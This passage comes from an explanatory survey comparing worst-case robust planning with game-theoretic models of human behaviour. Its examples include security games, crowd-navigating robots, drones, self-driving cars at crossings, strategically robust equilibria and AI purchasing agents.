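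The quantal-response model avoids a sharp cutoff by giving every gate some chance of an attack, but it can underestimate that chance. Yang and colleagues suspected that the least-guarded gate attracts people even when its payoff is poor. They tested this with 80 more players and four new sets of payoffs. In two of these, losing the least-guarded gate also meant a large loss for the defender, and over 10 percent of players attacked it. A plan based on a revised model, which predicted this attraction, put more guards at that gate, and nobody attacked it.

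More psychological detail didn't always help. Some of the defences used prospect theory, which describes how people overestimate small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. The quantal-response defences did significantly better than the standard prospect-theory ones in all seven original sets of payoffs. The standard prospect-theory defences assumed that every attacker would make the same choice, so allowing for variation between people may matter more than describing a typical person accurately.

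### Does a defender need a model of people?

The number λ is hard to estimate for real attackers, who rarely provide much data. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, therefore proposed a defence called MATCH that doesn't predict how often people make mistakes. It plans for the attacker's best choice but limits the damage from every other choice:

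defender's shortfall ≤ β × attacker's sacrifice

The shortfall is measured from the payoff the defender expects if the attacker chooses the gate that is best for the attacker. With β = 1, an attacker who gives up 2 points by choosing a different gate can lower the defender's expected payoff by at most 2 points. The defender can choose how far to rely on the attacker's self-interest by setting β. A β of 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as maximin, and a very large β gives the ordinary Stackelberg plan.

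In an experiment with 253 people, researchers compared MATCH with a quantal-response defence on 100 new sets of payoffs. MATCH did significantly better on 42 and significantly worse on 6, with no clear difference on the other 52. The players' choices were statistically inconsistent with the quantal-response model on 83 of the 100.

A poor estimate of λ might have explained this, so the team re-estimated it for 15 of the games MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that an estimate from one game may be of little use in another. With 41 new players, MATCH still did significantly better in eight games, with no clear difference in the other seven. Testing only games MATCH had won favoured it, but in all 15 games the refitted model also failed to match people's choices.

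Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the idea that people choose better options more often, but changed the definition of "better". Their model replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum:

Û_i = w₁·x_i + w₂·R_i + w₃·P_i

Here x_i is the probability of a guard, R_i the reward and P_i the penalty, written as a negative number. Unlike an expected payoff, this formula doesn't multiply the stakes by their probabilities. Data from 33 people gave weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Raising the probability of a guard by 10 percentage points therefore deterred people about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The new model was consistent with players' choices in 51 percent of the 100 earlier games, compared with 8 percent for the standard model.

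The researchers then tested a defence based on this model using 22 sets of payoffs, which they chose so that the competing defences would differ. The table shows the number of games in which one defence did significantly better than the other.

| Opposing defence and attackers | New model better | No clear difference | Opposing defence better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
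| MATCH with the new formula and a tuned β, online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| MATCH, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Perfect rationality, intelligence experts | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| MATCH, online workers, 24 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| MATCH, online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Much of the new model's lead over MATCH disappeared once MATCH used the same formula and a better β. Knowing how people judge a gate helped both kinds of defence. Using that knowledge seems to have mattered more than the choice between a robust method and a prediction.

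The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They chose somewhat more rationally than the online workers (estimated λ of 0.91 versus 0.77). The perfect-rationality defence still had a lower average than the new model in all 22 games, even though the model's weights came from online workers. This is better evidence that real attackers won't always choose their best target than a student experiment would be, although these experts were also playing a game.

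Real attackers may strike more than once, and *A Game of Thrones*, by Kar, Fang and colleagues, criticises earlier models for learning from past attacks without considering how attackers adapt to success or failure. For example, poachers may avoid a valley where they lost snares and return to one where they got away with a kill. The team later ran experiments lasting several weeks and tested a new model with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, where it did better than competing models.

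### Why does a cautious robot freeze?

Most people who meet a robot aren't trying to defeat it, so their usual behaviour is much further from the worst case than an opponent's would be. In a crowd, planning for the worst case can leave the robot with no path that counts as safe.

Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with a two-metre gap between them. If each could drift inwards at half a metre per second, the gap could close in two seconds. A planner that prepares for this will not enter the gap, even if the two people would have kept it open or stepped aside, and in a dense crowd it will reject every gap for the same reason.

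Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing-robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. They argued that better predictions of each person's path wouldn't solve it, because a dense crowd may have no clear path unless people make room for one another. A robot has to expect people to make some room for it too. Lo and colleagues describe a robot blocked by a stream of people. No complete route to its goal exists when it starts planning, but space can open up as it gets closer.

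Trautman and colleagues later tested the idea in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner that didn't account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. This shows that ignoring people's cooperation can make a robot less safe as well as slower, though the study didn't test maximin planning.

Expecting cooperation carries its own risk, because some people won't cooperate. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces* (2021), tried to limit that risk by using the worst case only where a collision is possible. Their robot plans in a stochastic game and chooses actions that maximise

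E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} ] + min over b_T of Q(x_T, a_T, b_T)

The robot uses its ordinary predictions of pedestrians until the final step, when it and the pedestrian are about to pass each other. At that step it considers the worst action the pedestrian could take. In practice, the planner rejects any plan in which a pedestrian could cause a collision by changing speed by up to 0.7 metres per second within a second.

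The researchers watched people respond to a robot in a public atrium. Some cooperated with it, some kept well away, and others walked closely in front of it without yielding. The researchers then simulated pedestrians of all three types, but the robot's planner predicted that everyone would cooperate. In 20 simulated trials, the robot had to cross paths with three pedestrians.

| Planner | Average delay | Trials where the first plan included slowing down |
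|---|---|---|
| Worst case throughout | 4.95 s | 100% |
| Expects cooperation, slows if a collision is imminent | 3.35 s | 30% |
| Worst case only at the final step | 3.22 s | 85% |

None of the planners had a collision, so the fully worst-case planner's extra delay of about 1.7 seconds did not make it safer. The other two planners' delays differed little compared with the variation between trials. Those two differed mainly in how often they had to slow down unexpectedly. All three robots slowed down in every trial, but the cooperative planner's first plan left out the slowdown 70 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the new planner. Without its collision check, the cooperative planner would have collided in 70 percent of trials.

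In a separate test with one pedestrian at a time, the new planner's average delay was 0.66 seconds with cooperative pedestrians, 1.09 seconds with cautious ones, and 1.60 seconds with aggressive ones. Cautious pedestrians caused a longer delay than cooperative ones because they sometimes waited when the planner predicted they would go first.

These results depend on how well three simulated types represent the people in the atrium. Lo and colleagues also exclude hostile pedestrians, who might cause trouble long before the final step.

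### The case for a worst-case drone

Christie and Losey, in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2026), defend a more thorough use of the worst case, without claiming that people are hostile. They argue that any model of a person will sometimes be wrong, and that a small surprise can then cause an accident if a robot relies on the model. Suppose a drone turns across a worker's path because it predicts that the worker will stop. If the worker keeps walking, the manoeuvre that looked safest creates a risk of collision.

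A plan that is safe against the worst response is also safe against every milder one. The designer doesn't need to know whether the worker kept walking out of impatience or because they didn't see the drone. Christie and Losey therefore treat the encounter as a zero-sum game and look for the drone's plan u that solves

min over u of [ max over w of J(u, w) ]

J is the drone's total cost, including a penalty for getting too close, and w is the person's sequence of movements. As in a robust MDP, the planner moves first, because the drone can't rely on seeing the person's movements before it acts.

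The argument is particularly strong for physical safety. A planner can learn the limits of human movement much more reliably than it can learn human intentions. Someone walking across a room can't be five metres away a tenth of a second later, whatever they want and however used to drones they have become. An uncertainty set based on such limits stays valid when people change their habits, whereas the corridor survey's main weakness was that it went out of date. The drone also loses only a little time by moving aside, but could injure someone if it doesn't.

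Christie and Losey accept that unlimited caution would make a robot useless. If the imagined person can do anything, the drone may simply keep retreating. They therefore let the designer restrict the person's movements to those near a predicted path ŵ:

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ λ

This λ is a safety margin, unrelated to the λ in quantal response. As the margin grows, the drone relies less on its prediction and plans for larger deviations from it. In simulations with up to ten people, larger margins led to fewer collisions and longer routes. But a small margin brings back some of the original problem, because a bad prediction puts the whole set of movements the drone plans for in the wrong place.

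Solving this game exactly takes too long for a moving robot, and took more than an hour in one simulated driving task. Christie and Losey's planner starts from a simplified version of the game that it can solve quickly. It then randomly changes the person's movements, mostly keeping changes that increase the drone's cost, and adjusts the drone's own plan to reduce that cost. The drone repeats this search as it flies. Each search has limited time and may miss the true worst case, so the drone lacks the exact solution's full guarantee.

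In a test of the new planner, 24 people walked around a room collecting blocks for a Lego tower while a drone circled the same space. Each person spent five minutes with the new planner and five with a competing one. With the new planner, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and participants rated it as safer and more attentive. It also completed at least as many circuits on average, so the improvement didn't come from staying out of the way.

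The paper labels its test statistics as F-values, but the reported p-values fit them only if they are t-values. The tests also seem to use about 88 observations from the 24 people. If they treat repeated observations of one person as independent, they overstate the result's certainty.

A bigger limitation is that the rival planner also solved a game, but used only the simplified method. The study therefore supports the new search method more directly than it supports worst-case planning. It doesn't show how the drone would have compared with one whose planner predicted what the workers wanted. The workers also had nothing to gain by making the drone move aside.

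### Do people take advantage of cautious machines?

A pedestrian in a hurry can benefit from a machine that always gives way. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used a game-theoretic model of street crossing to predict the effects of self-driving cars. People hesitate to step in front of a human driver partly because the driver might not stop. If they know that a self-driving car will always stop, they can cross whenever they like. He concluded that this could make city centres better for walking but also slow self-driving cars enough to put passengers off.

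The car still avoids hitting anyone, but it travels more slowly than it did when people were polite. Suppose a car passes 20 pedestrians on a trip and loses 5 seconds whenever one steps out. If 10 percent of them step out, the car loses 10 seconds. If people learn that it always stops and 60 percent step out, it loses a minute.

Millard-Ball's prediction assumes that people will notice the car's policy and that they will be willing to take advantage of it. Experiments support the second assumption. In *Algorithm Exploitation*, Karpus and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with either a human or an AI partner. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they were less likely to cooperate in return. They were exploiting the cooperation they expected, rather than protecting themselves from a machine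 they distrusted.

This tendency varies by country. *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (Karpus et al., 2025) compared people in Japan and the United States. The Americans exploited cooperative artificial agents more than they did people, while the Japanese participants treated the two about equally. An estimate of how often people yield to a robot in one country may therefore not hold in another, even if the robot follows the same policy.

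An economic game also leaves out the physical risk of stepping in front of a car. In the atrium that Lo and colleagues observed, some people cut in front of the robot, but others gave the same robot more room than it needed. A planner that assumes everyone will exploit the robot would be wrong about part of the crowd.

Robotaxi companies have had to choose a policy before the question is settled. In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, said that it had been making its cars more assertive to help them cope with busy streets. This fits the prediction that too much caution can make a car perform worse. It isn't evidence that pedestrians had learned to exploit the cars, because an overly cautious car can also get stuck among road users who are paying it no attention. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to track how often people step out in front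 of the cars as a neighbourhood gets used to them, and compare this with how often they step out in front of human drivers.

### What can half an hour of play reveal?

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, each point was worth one cent, so the largest penalties cost players about ten cents. People spent an average of 28 minutes on 40 games and didn't find out whether any attack had succeeded until the end. This design works well for measuring how people react to a schedule they have just seen, but it can't show how they would behave after months of watching the guards, or if getting caught meant prison. Higher stakes might make attackers calculate more carefully, which would help the perfect-rationality defence, or frighten them away from gates that the models predict they will attack.

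The drone study had a similar limitation. Five minutes was long enough for people to notice that a drone kept its distance, but probably too short for them to form new habits around it. The loss that worried Millard-Ball would appear only after people had learned what they could get away with around the machine.

These experiments also provide little evidence about rectangularity. The gate game has only one decision, so it has no separate states for a rectangular set to treat as independent. The planners for robots and drones plan several steps ahead, but neither team built a rectangular uncertainty set from data on how people behave in each state. A direct test would have the same people interact with a rectangular robust planner and a game-theoretic one in a building with several different situations, for long enough that they could change how they treat each machine.

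## Can worst-case planning and strategic modelling be combined?

A planner can treat different kinds of uncertainty differently. It can assume the worst about a wet floor and still expect the pedestrian on it to act out of self-interest. It can also predict what the pedestrian will do and guard against that prediction being slightly wrong. Methods that combine worst-case planning with game-theoretic models differ mainly in which uncertainties they apply worst-case assumptions to, and each still assumes something about how people behave.

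### Strategic players in an uncertain world

A robust Markov game keeps every person as a player and uses uncertainty sets for the transition kernel. Player i judges a set of policies π, one for each player, by its own worst case:

V_i(π) = min over P in 𝒫_i of R_i(π, P)

Here R_i is player i's return and 𝒫_i is that player's uncertainty set. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its V_i by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In effect, each player faces a separate nature, so a robot and a pedestrian on a wet floor can each prepare for the slip that would be worst for them, even if the two slips couldn't both happen.

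Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, show that a small change in the environment can greatly change the outcome of an ordinary equilibrium. In their example, a fisherman chooses between legal and illegal fishing, and the police choose whether to patrol. The state of the game is the number of times the fisherman has been punished, and he loses his licence after 100 punishments. The transitions between states depend on a single number, p. Their Nash equilibrium ends with the fisherman losing his licence when p is 0.049, but leads to no punishment when p is 0.051. The robust equilibrium is the same for both values, which no realistic survey could tell apart.

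The uncertainty sets in this work are sa-rectangular for each player, with "a" now standing for the combination of everyone's actions. The planner can therefore still work backwards, solving a small game in each state. Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a policy for each player that is within ε of its best robust response, using about this many samples:

S·H³ · (A₁ × A₂ × … × A_n) / ε² · min{H, 1/σ}

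S is the number of states, H the number of steps, A_i the number of actions for player i, and σ the size of the smallest uncertainty set. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Every method provably needs at least the same expression with the largest A_i in place of the product. With six players who have five actions each, the product is 15,625 and the largest A_i is 5, so a large gap remains between what the algorithm uses and what might be possible.

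The samples come from a simulator that can be run from any state with any combination of actions. The simulator only has to reproduce what happens after people act, which makes it easier to build than one that also has to predict their actions. The algorithm computes those actions from people's rewards, which are assumed to be known.

Computation is a bigger problem. Uncertain rewards can make even a two-player zero-sum game PPAD-hard, and McMahan and colleagues show that the same is true of uncertain transitions in a game with only two steps. But they also prove that a robust game with s-rectangular uncertainty has the same equilibria as an ordinary game with a penalty on the players' policies. Suppose a player's table of rewards may contain errors whose squares add up to at most r². The worst errors then cost the player

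r · ‖π₁‖ · ‖π₂‖

where ‖π_i‖ is the square root of the sum of player i's squared action probabilities. If both players always take one action, the cost is r. If both choose evenly between two actions, it is r/2, because the worst errors can no longer all fall on one cell of the table. Caution about rewards therefore has the same effect as a bonus for spreading one's choices. Programmers often add such bonuses to make learning more stable, and the result shows what kind of uncertainty they protect against.

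The hardness comes from the penalty, which here multiplies the two players' policies together and so can make a zero-sum game behave like a general-sum one. McMahan and colleagues can solve the two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time if the penalty splits into one part for each player.

### Two meanings of a robust equilibrium

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a stricter definition of "robust Nash equilibrium". The policies must form an ordinary Nash equilibrium under every kernel in the set, so no player would want to switch policy after learning the true kernel.

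Such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose a pedestrian in the delivery robot's corridor always yields, but the floor is wet, so the robot's probability of getting across is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Going is worth between 4 and 8.8, and the detour is worth 5.9. The robot's best response is to go if the probability is 0.9 and take the detour if it is 0.5, so neither policy is a best response under every kernel. Under the weaker definition, the robot plans for a probability of 0.5 and takes the detour.

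He and Parker want to prove guarantees about systems before anyone uses them, such as that a drone will reach its target with at least 95 percent probability whatever other aircraft do. They give each transition probability a lower and an upper limit and add nature to the game as a player. In a zero-sum game, nature joins the opponent's side, and the value of the game is the same whether nature moves before or after the players. Their software solved these games about as quickly as ordinary ones.

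In a two-player general-sum game, nature becomes a third player that minimises the other two's combined reward. That isn't enough to find a robust equilibrium, because the kernel with the lowest combined reward may not be the one that gives either player the strongest reason to deviate. The algorithm therefore checks each candidate equilibrium separately for both players, to see whether any kernel in the set would make changing policy worthwhile.

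All these methods still assume that people know their own interests and play their equilibrium strategies. For example, a robust Markov game protects the robot if the floor is more slippery than expected, but not if a pedestrian departs from the equilibrium because they are looking at a phone.

### Guarding against behaviour near the equilibrium

Another approach moves the worst case from the floor to the people. Dörfler (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, presents the strategically robust equilibrium, which he developed with Nicolas Lanzetti and other researchers. Each player i chooses

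π_i = the π that maximises [ min over σ in B_ε(π_−i) of U_i(π, σ) ]

Here π_−i is what the other players do in equilibrium, B_ε(π_−i) is the set of all behaviours within a distance ε of it, and U_i is player i's average payoff. When ε is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium. When ε is large enough that the set includes every behaviour, each player uses a security strategy, which guarantees its security value.

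This set is centred on the other agents' equilibrium play, which already accounts for the planner's policy, so the set shifts when the equilibrium changes, unlike a set built from a survey.

Dörfler's main example is a family waiting to cross the street as a self-driving car approaches. The car's payoff comes first.

| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car maintains speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
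| Car decelerates | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| Car stops | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the car maintains its speed and the family waits. In another, the car stops and the family crosses. In the third, the car decelerates 55 percent of the time and otherwise stops, and the family crosses about 64 percent of the time.

The car does best in the first equilibrium, but only if the family is certain to wait. If families cross with probability q, the car's expected payoff is 10 − 60q if it maintains speed and 9 − 14q if it decelerates.

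| Families that cross anyway | Maintain speed | Decelerate | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 3% | 8.2 | 8.58 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 20% | −2 | 6.2 | 0 |

When the car and the family both follow security strategies, neither moves. The car stops because any other choice could end in a collision, and the family waits because the car might not stop.

Most drivers would slow down a little while the family waits. This outcome is a strategically robust equilibrium for a wide range of ε. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who was sure the family would wait would earn one point more by keeping their speed. Two worst-case planners wouldn't produce it either.

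Let ε be the largest share of the other side's behaviour that may change. If the family's equilibrium action is to wait, the car prepares for a share ε of families to cross. Its possible payoffs are then 10 − 60ε, 9 − 14ε if it decelerates, and 0, so it decelerates when ε is between about 0.02 and 0.64. The family waits in response, since it would lose at least 10 by crossing in front of a moving car.

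The equilibrium where the car stops and the family crosses lasts only until ε reaches 0.1. Beyond that, the family fears that the car might not stop when it should, and the worst-case payoff for crossing, 10 − 110ε, falls below the −1 for waiting. Between 0.1 and 0.64, the only equilibrium is for the car to decelerate and the family to wait. Moderate caution therefore also determines which equilibrium to expect, something ordinary game theory did not do in the corridor.

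Evidence from traffic supports part of this argument. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* compared four game-theoretic models, combining two ways of assigning payoffs with two ways of solving the game, and found that drivers and pedestrians don't behave as a Nash equilibrium predicts. This result is a reason to look for another solution concept, but it doesn't show that people follow the one discussed here.

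### What counts as a small change in behaviour?

The distance in the definition comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth from one shape to another with the least work. The planner first decides how far apart any two actions are. The distance between two behaviours is then the least total work needed to turn one's action probabilities into the other's, where the work for each move is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves.

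Suppose a pedestrian can wait, walk across or run across. The planner might set the distance from waiting to walking at 1 and from waiting to running at 2. With ε = 0.1, it prepares for 10 percent of waiting pedestrians to walk out, or for 5 percent to run out. In the street-crossing game, any two actions are 1 apart, so ε is the share of pedestrians whose action changes.

The calculation inside the definition looks difficult, because the planner has to search over all nearby behaviours. An equivalent version replaces the limit ε with a price. An imagined adversary may swap any action a for another action â, but has to pay the planner λ times the distance between them:

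worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of { average over a of min over â of [ U(π, â) + λ·d(a, â) ] − λ·ε }

When the car decelerates, the family's crossing lowers its score by 14 points. With a penalty of 14, the adversary gains nothing by swapping "wait" for "cross", and the formula gives 9 − 14ε, as before.

With more than two players, the planner defines the set around the joint behaviour of all the others, so the set includes coordinated changes. In the hall with three exits, a planner that assumed independence put the chance of all three being closed at 0.0125 percent. If any two different combinations of actions are a distance of 1 apart, a planner that uses the joint set with an ε of 0.01 prepares for a chance of slightly over 1 percent.

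A strategically robust equilibrium exists whenever the standard conditions for a Nash equilibrium hold, for example when every player has finitely many actions. Dörfler also reports that computing one is in PPAD, so it is no harder in general than computing a Nash equilibrium, and that the same kind of solver can find either in two-player games. The extra protection therefore requires little additional computation, but someone has to choose ε and the distances, and the theory provides no way to derive them from what people want.

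### Why can caution make everyone better off?

Robust planning usually lowers the average return to improve the worst case, but in many of Dörfler's examples every player's average payoff rises. The hospital's auditing problem shows how this happens.

In the game's Nash equilibrium, the audit rate and the cheating rate are both 25 percent, and the hospital earns 1.75 and the employee 0. Suppose each side prepares for the other's rate to be up to 10 percentage points higher than it actually is. At a 15 percent audit rate, the employee prepares for 25 percent, the rate at which cheating stops being worthwhile. At a 15 percent cheating rate, the hospital also prepares for 25 percent, the rate at which auditing becomes worthwhile. The new equilibrium is therefore 15 percent for both rates, and the hospital now earns 2.19 and the employee 0.06.

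The hospital and the employee both gain because each overestimates the threat from the other. The employee cheats less than is in their interest, so the hospital can spend less on audits.

Competing firms can gain in the same way. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each unit earns a profit of 12 minus the total number of units they make. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 4 × 4 = 16. If each prepares for its rival to make 3 units more than expected, each makes only 3 and earns 3 × 6 = 18. This caution has the same effect on output as a rise in each firm's own costs. If they prepare for 6 extra units, each makes 2 and earns 16 again. If they are more cautious than that, they earn less than in the Nash equilibrium.

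The result is good for the two firms but not for their customers, who aren't players in this game and pay 2 more for each unit when the margin is 3 units. The firms reach the same outcome that a price-fixing agreement would have produced, without having agreed on anything.

The gains also depend on the other side sharing the planner's caution. If the hospital audits 15 percent of accesses and the employee compares average payoffs, cheating is worth 0.4 and the employee cheats every time. The hospital then earns −1.55, when auditing everything would guarantee it 1. Its robust policy covered cheating rates of up to 25 percent, and a self-interested employee who doesn't share its caution exceeds that limit.

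### Longer games and larger crowds

The street-crossing game has only one move. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, extend the idea to games played over time, using a standard model from control engineering in which the state changes linearly with the players' actions and costs are quadratic. Each player plans against an imagined adversary who is penalised for departing from the other players' policies. The paper proves that there is exactly one equilibrium of this kind that holds from every point in the game. Its policies depend only on the current state, and a computer can find them efficiently by working backwards. In simulations of some games, caution again improved the players' payoffs.

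In a game with many players, each player may care only about the total effect of everyone's choices. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) models uncertainty about that total and applies the method to drivers deciding when to charge electric cars. Each driver can allow a margin for the combined demand without modelling every other driver.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, add quantal response and aversion to risk. One version of their model values a policy at

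−(1/τ) · ln( average over the others' actions of exp(−τ·u) )

where u is the payoff and τ measures aversion to risk. Suppose 3 percent of families cross and τ is 0.1. The car then values decelerating at 8.1, a little below its average payoff of 8.58. It values maintaining speed at −15.7, although the average payoff is 8.2, because the formula gives so much weight to the rare collision.

This formula also has a worst-case reading, in which an adversary can change the others' behaviour but faces a larger penalty the further that behaviour departs from the prediction. The adversary can't introduce an action that the others are predicted never to take. Quantal response helps because it gives every action some probability.

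If the agents are risk-averse enough and their choices are random enough, the equilibrium is unique and easy to compute. It also changes smoothly with the estimated payoffs, whereas a tiny error in those estimates can produce a completely different Nash equilibrium policy. In tests on coordination tasks, the agents did about as well as Nash-based ones with the partners they had trained with, and much better with unfamiliar partners. The model treats the transition kernel and the other players as separate sources of risk, so a planner can be more cautious about one than the other.

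### How far should a planner trust its model of an opponent?

Equilibrium is a poor starting point if the planner has watched an opponent and knows that they have a habit. The planner could exploit the habit, but then a wrong model, or an opponent who changes, could exploit the planner. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) use a number p between 0 and 1 to express how much the planner trusts its model. Their restricted Nash response solves

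max over π of [ p·U(π, σ_model) + (1 − p)·min over σ of U(π, σ) ]

The planner acts as though the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the planner most. In a zero-sum game, the action that hurts the planner most is also the best one for the opponent, so the solution is an equilibrium of a modified game.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss costs 1, and the model predicts that the opponent will play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

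| Trust in the model (p) | Policy | Average if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.89 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle policy captures two thirds of the possible gain for one third of the risk. No other policy with the same worst case earns more against the model, because such a policy would also score higher in the formula. The planner can therefore vary p to trace the whole trade-off curve between exploiting its opponent and being safe from exploitation. Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em poker. Their programs still exploited opponents' habits, and lost much less than ordinary best responses when opponents didn't have those habits.

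A single p is crude if the planner has seen some situations thousands of times and others never. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009), Johanson and Bowling made trust in each part of the model increase with the number of observations supporting it.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) examines when a player can exploit an opponent over repeated rounds and still guarantee at least the equilibrium value overall. The player can risk only as much as the opponent has already given away, on average, through choices that lose against equilibrium play. This is impossible in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each action a third of the time averages zero against everyone, so no choice by the opponent gives anything away. It is possible in poker because some plays lose money against any sound strategy.

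These methods are better suited to modelling opponents than pedestrians. The formula covers people who follow a fixed habit and people who want the planner to fail, but not people who respond to the planner for their own reasons. In a general-sum game, its worst-case part can also include behaviour that hurts the person being modelled, such as walking into a standoff.

### Less pessimism with the same uncertainty set

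A planner can also keep an ordinary uncertainty set and choose more carefully among the policies that tie for the best worst-case result. For example, if a robust planner has to move a table with a partner who may refuse to lift, it rates lifting and standing still equally, because in the worst case the partner refuses and the table doesn't move either way.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a way to break such ties. A best-effort policy maximises the worst-case return, and no other policy does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. Lifting never does worse than standing still and does better if the partner lifts too, so a robot following a best-effort policy lifts. The paper proves that such a policy always exists for s-rectangular sets, and that finding one takes only slightly more computation than ordinary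 robust planning.

The rule never accepts a lower worst-case return, so it affects the choice only when there is a tie. A best-effort robot in the corridor still takes the detour. The rule would make it go instead only if the lower limit on the yielding rate were about 62 percent, where going and taking the detour guarantee the same return.

Minimax regret does accept a lower guarantee. It measures each policy against the best one for the true kernel and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

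min over π of max over P in 𝒫 of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ]

If only 40 percent of people yield, the robot's average return is 2.38 lower when it goes than when it takes the detour. If 90 percent yield, going is better by 3.02. A robot that goes on 56 percent of trips and takes the detour on the rest averages at most 1.33 less than the better option in either case. However, its guaranteed average return is about 4.57, compared with 5.9 for always taking the detour.

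This is a reasonable compromise if the yielding rate is fixed and the planner just doesn't know it. But computing it can be much harder than robust planning. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain. The formula also compares π and π′ under the same kernel, so, like external regret, it ignores how other agents might respond differently to each policy.

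### Letting the uncertainty set depend on the policy

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, removes that restriction. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives a probability to each environment it considers possible. An infra-Bayesian agent gives a weight to each of several uncertainty sets, and plans for the worst case within each one. A simple version of its objective is

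max over π of Σ_h w_h · [ min over P in 𝒫_h(π) of R(π, P) ]

Here w_h is the weight of hypothesis h, and the set 𝒫_h(π) may depend on the agent's own policy.

Suppose the delivery robot considers two hypotheses about the corridor. Under the first, people adapt, so 90 percent yield to a robot that always goes and 40 percent to one that always takes the detour. Under the second, the yielding rate could be anything from 40 to 90 percent whatever the robot does. Going is worth 8.92 under the first hypothesis and at least 3.52 under the second. If the robot gives the two hypotheses equal weight, going scores 6.22, which beats the detour's 5.9. The robot will go if the first hypothesis has a weight above about 0.44. A standard robust planner would put all these yielding rates into one set and take the detour.

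Reinforcement learning normally uses environments that react to the agent's actions but not to its policy. The theory represents reactions to a policy with a construction called Nirvana. For each policy, the set of possible environments includes one that behaves as people would if they expected that policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, that environment sends it to a state with an enormous reward. The worst case is the environment that gives the lowest reward, so it is never one meant for a different policy. It is therefore one in which people have correctly anticipated what the agent does.

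When an infra-Bayesian agent updates its beliefs after an observation, it keeps a record of how well its policy would have done in the situations that didn't arise. This avoids the time-inconsistency found with non-rectangular sets.

Aryal and colleagues built reinforcement learning agents on this theory and found that they were more robust in the worst case than classical agents. The approach addresses the reaction problem more directly than the other hybrids do, but someone has to specify how people might react to each policy. A few surveys can't supply that information for an office robot with thousands of possible policies. The hypotheses also don't have to account for people's goals, so they may include pedestrians who respond to a polite robot by walking into it.

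## What changes when AI agents meet people and other AI systems?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, for example by searching websites, sending messages and making payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, software trained to produce text. An agent that trades online may deal with more strangers in a day than an office robot meets in a year, and many of them may be AI agents too.

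### A purchasing agent and its surroundings

Suppose an agent buys stock for a small chain of shops. It takes requests from customers, compares offers from sellers and pays for what it orders. A robust MDP could represent the agent's whole environment with one uncertainty set, but a different assumption fails first for each part of that environment.

| Surroundings | Goals | Assumption that fails first |
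|---|---|---|
| Network faults and random price changes | None | Trouble with one seller is unrelated to trouble with another |
| Customers and sellers | Their own | Behaviour stays the same when the agent changes its policy |
| Fraudsters | Opposed to the agent's | The set contains everything they might do |
| Other AI agents | Usually their owners' | Separate agents make separate decisions |

A robust MDP fits network faults best because they aren't strategic attempts to spoil a purchase. But if several sellers rent computers from the same cloud provider, one outage can cut off both the agent's first choice and its backup. A planner that multiplies the sellers' separate failure rates wrongly assumes that the failures are independent, the same mistake the robot makes in the hall with three exits.

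Sellers want to sell, so the agent can safely leave sellers who turn down every order out of its worst-case model. How sellers react to the agent's buying rule is harder to model. Suppose three sellers ask 70, 80 and 90 for an item worth 100 to the shop, and the agent accepts whichever offer arrives first. If the offers arrive in random order, it pays 80 on average. Once the sellers notice that the agent takes the first offer regardless of price, they have an incentive to reply instantly and ask for 99. An uncertainty set built from the agent's past purchases would include no price above 90.

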